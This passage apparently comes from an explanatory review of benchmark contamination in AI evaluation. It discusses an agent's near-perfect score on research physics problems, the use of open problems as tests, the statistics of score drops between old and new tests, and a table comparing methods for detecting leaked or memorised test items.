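GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116, or about $2.30 per problem. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was worded slightly loosely and required an equation that would produce a given curve.

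Many contributors made their problem by changing something in a calculation they had already published. One problem concerns the Page time of a black string, roughly the time at which information starts to come back out. A published paper gives the method for five dimensions, and the problem asks for the answer in four. A co-author of the paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. As with the altered puzzles, changing the problem reveals when an agent is only copying.

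The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not copy comes from mistakes in the answer key, which a leaked copy would also have contained. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. GPT-6 Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

This matters because the team could not entirely rule out leaks. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, and one solution appeared in print after the experiments. Each agent was also run only once. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to above 99%, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. Still, neither the possible leaks nor the limited sample comes close to explaining the result as recall of the answers.

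The agents did rely on memory in another sense. They lost little accuracy without web search, even on problems that depended on detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of it. Physicists remember formulas too, and the test also requires an agent to find the right one, adapt it to a case nobody has published and complete the calculation without error.

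Progress here has been fast. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (February 2025) reported that models failed to solve most of its research-level problems. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison doesn't give an exact rate of improvement.

Open problems are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answer beforehand and so it cannot have leaked. Chandra and colleagues list several in mathematics that AI agents have solved. They include the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and a famous conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how far a fluid can seep through a random network. A computer has checked versions of both proofs line by line, which rules out lenient marking. The agents could still build on known methods and partial results, as human mathematicians do.

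Solving open problems is the strongest evidence described here of ability beyond recall. But companies announce the problems their agents solve and seldom say how many others they tried, so the success rate is usually unknown. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) fixes a list of 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics in advance, so that failures are counted too.

It also chose problems whose proposed solutions people can check fairly clearly, as did Chandra and colleagues. They describe their own problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Much of physics comes before that stage, in deciding which questions are worth asking and how to turn them into calculations. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck, and agents had not yet made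 a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. A bad argument can also produce a correct final number, so *PHYRD* does not accept numerical agreement as proof that a derivation is valid. These results are therefore strong evidence about problems with checkable answers but weak evidence about the rest of research.

### How large a drop has to be

Where an old test and a new one do exist side by side, the size of the drop is easy to misread. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 84% on a new one, with 500 questions in each. The standard error of the difference is

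√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The drop is therefore 6 points, plus or minus about 4 (a 95% interval). Chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation for all of it, but the new questions may be harder.

Reference models that cannot have seen the old test help to settle this. Suppose they fall from 70% to 66%. If the new questions are harder for everyone by the same amount, difficulty explains 4 of the 6 points and 2 remain. But the reference models' drop is uncertain too, by about 5.8 points if we treat them as a single model, and the two uncertainties combine:

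√(4.2² + 5.8²) ≈ 7.1

The result is 2 points, plus or minus about 7, so the old score might be inflated by as much as 9 points or not at all.

An analysis that accounted for the models answering the same questions would narrow the 7-point margin of error somewhat. An unusually hard set of questions tends to lower all their scores, so part of the uncertainty cancels in a comparison between them. If the correlation between the model's errors and the references' errors is 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

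The choice of scale also matters. A four-point drop is more significant at 90% accuracy than at 70%, because the model makes fewer errors to begin with. On the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used for ImageNet, the references' drop from 70% to 66% corresponds to a drop from 90% to about 88%. That would leave 4 points unexplained instead of 2, which is still within the margin of about 5, so the answer still isn't clear. The best reference models score close to the model under test, because the choice of scale then hardly matters.

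Showing independently that the two sets were equally hard would change the conclusion more than any refinement of the statistics. The testers would no longer need the reference models, and the finding would go back to 6 points, plus or minus 4, which is good evidence that the old score was inflated. Zhang and colleagues put so much effort into matching steps, answer sizes and human solving times for this reason.

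A test with more questions can detect smaller effects. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting it from 7 points to 2 takes 12 or 13 times as many, or about 6,300 in each test. The questions also have to be different, because fifty versions of the same problem, as in GSM-Symbolic, add much less information than fifty separate problems.

### What each method rules out

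The table compares the five methods with controlled retraining without the suspect data, as in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' work on renditions, and with image removal, as in B-Clean. Most of these methods do not rule out gains from practice on a test's format, but researchers who only want to compare models can give every model the same practice, as in train-before-test.

| Method | Copied items | Familiar domains | Shortcuts | Tuning to the test |
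|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written twin | Ruled out until the new questions leak | Not tested, since the twin copies the domain | Exposes only quirks of the old questions | Exposes tuning to the old questions, but not practice on the format |
| Altered questions | Exposes memorised answers, but not memorised methods | Not tested, unless the rules themselves are new | Exposes a shortcut if the change breaks it, as with irrelevant details | Exposes some tuning to the old wording |
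| Questions after the cutoff | Ruled out if the cutoff is accurate and the model cannot search the web | Not tested | Not tested, since new questions often follow old patterns | Ruled out for the new questions at first, but not practice on the format |
| Private test | Ruled out while the questions stay secret | Not tested | Not tested | Limited only if the owner restricts attempts |
| Unpublished and open problems | Answers very unlikely to leak, or unknown to anyone | Partly tested, since the result is new but the methods may be familiar | Unlikely to give a correct calculation, and no help with a checked proof | Hard to do, though developers can practise similar problems |
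| Controlled retraining | Measures their effect if the researchers can find and remove them | Measures their effect if the researchers remove the whole domain | Measures their effect only if the researchers can remove the cue | Not tested |
| Image removal | Exposes answers recalled from the question's text, but not from the picture | Not tested | Exposes cues in the wording, but not in the picture | Exposes practice on the wording, but not other tuning |
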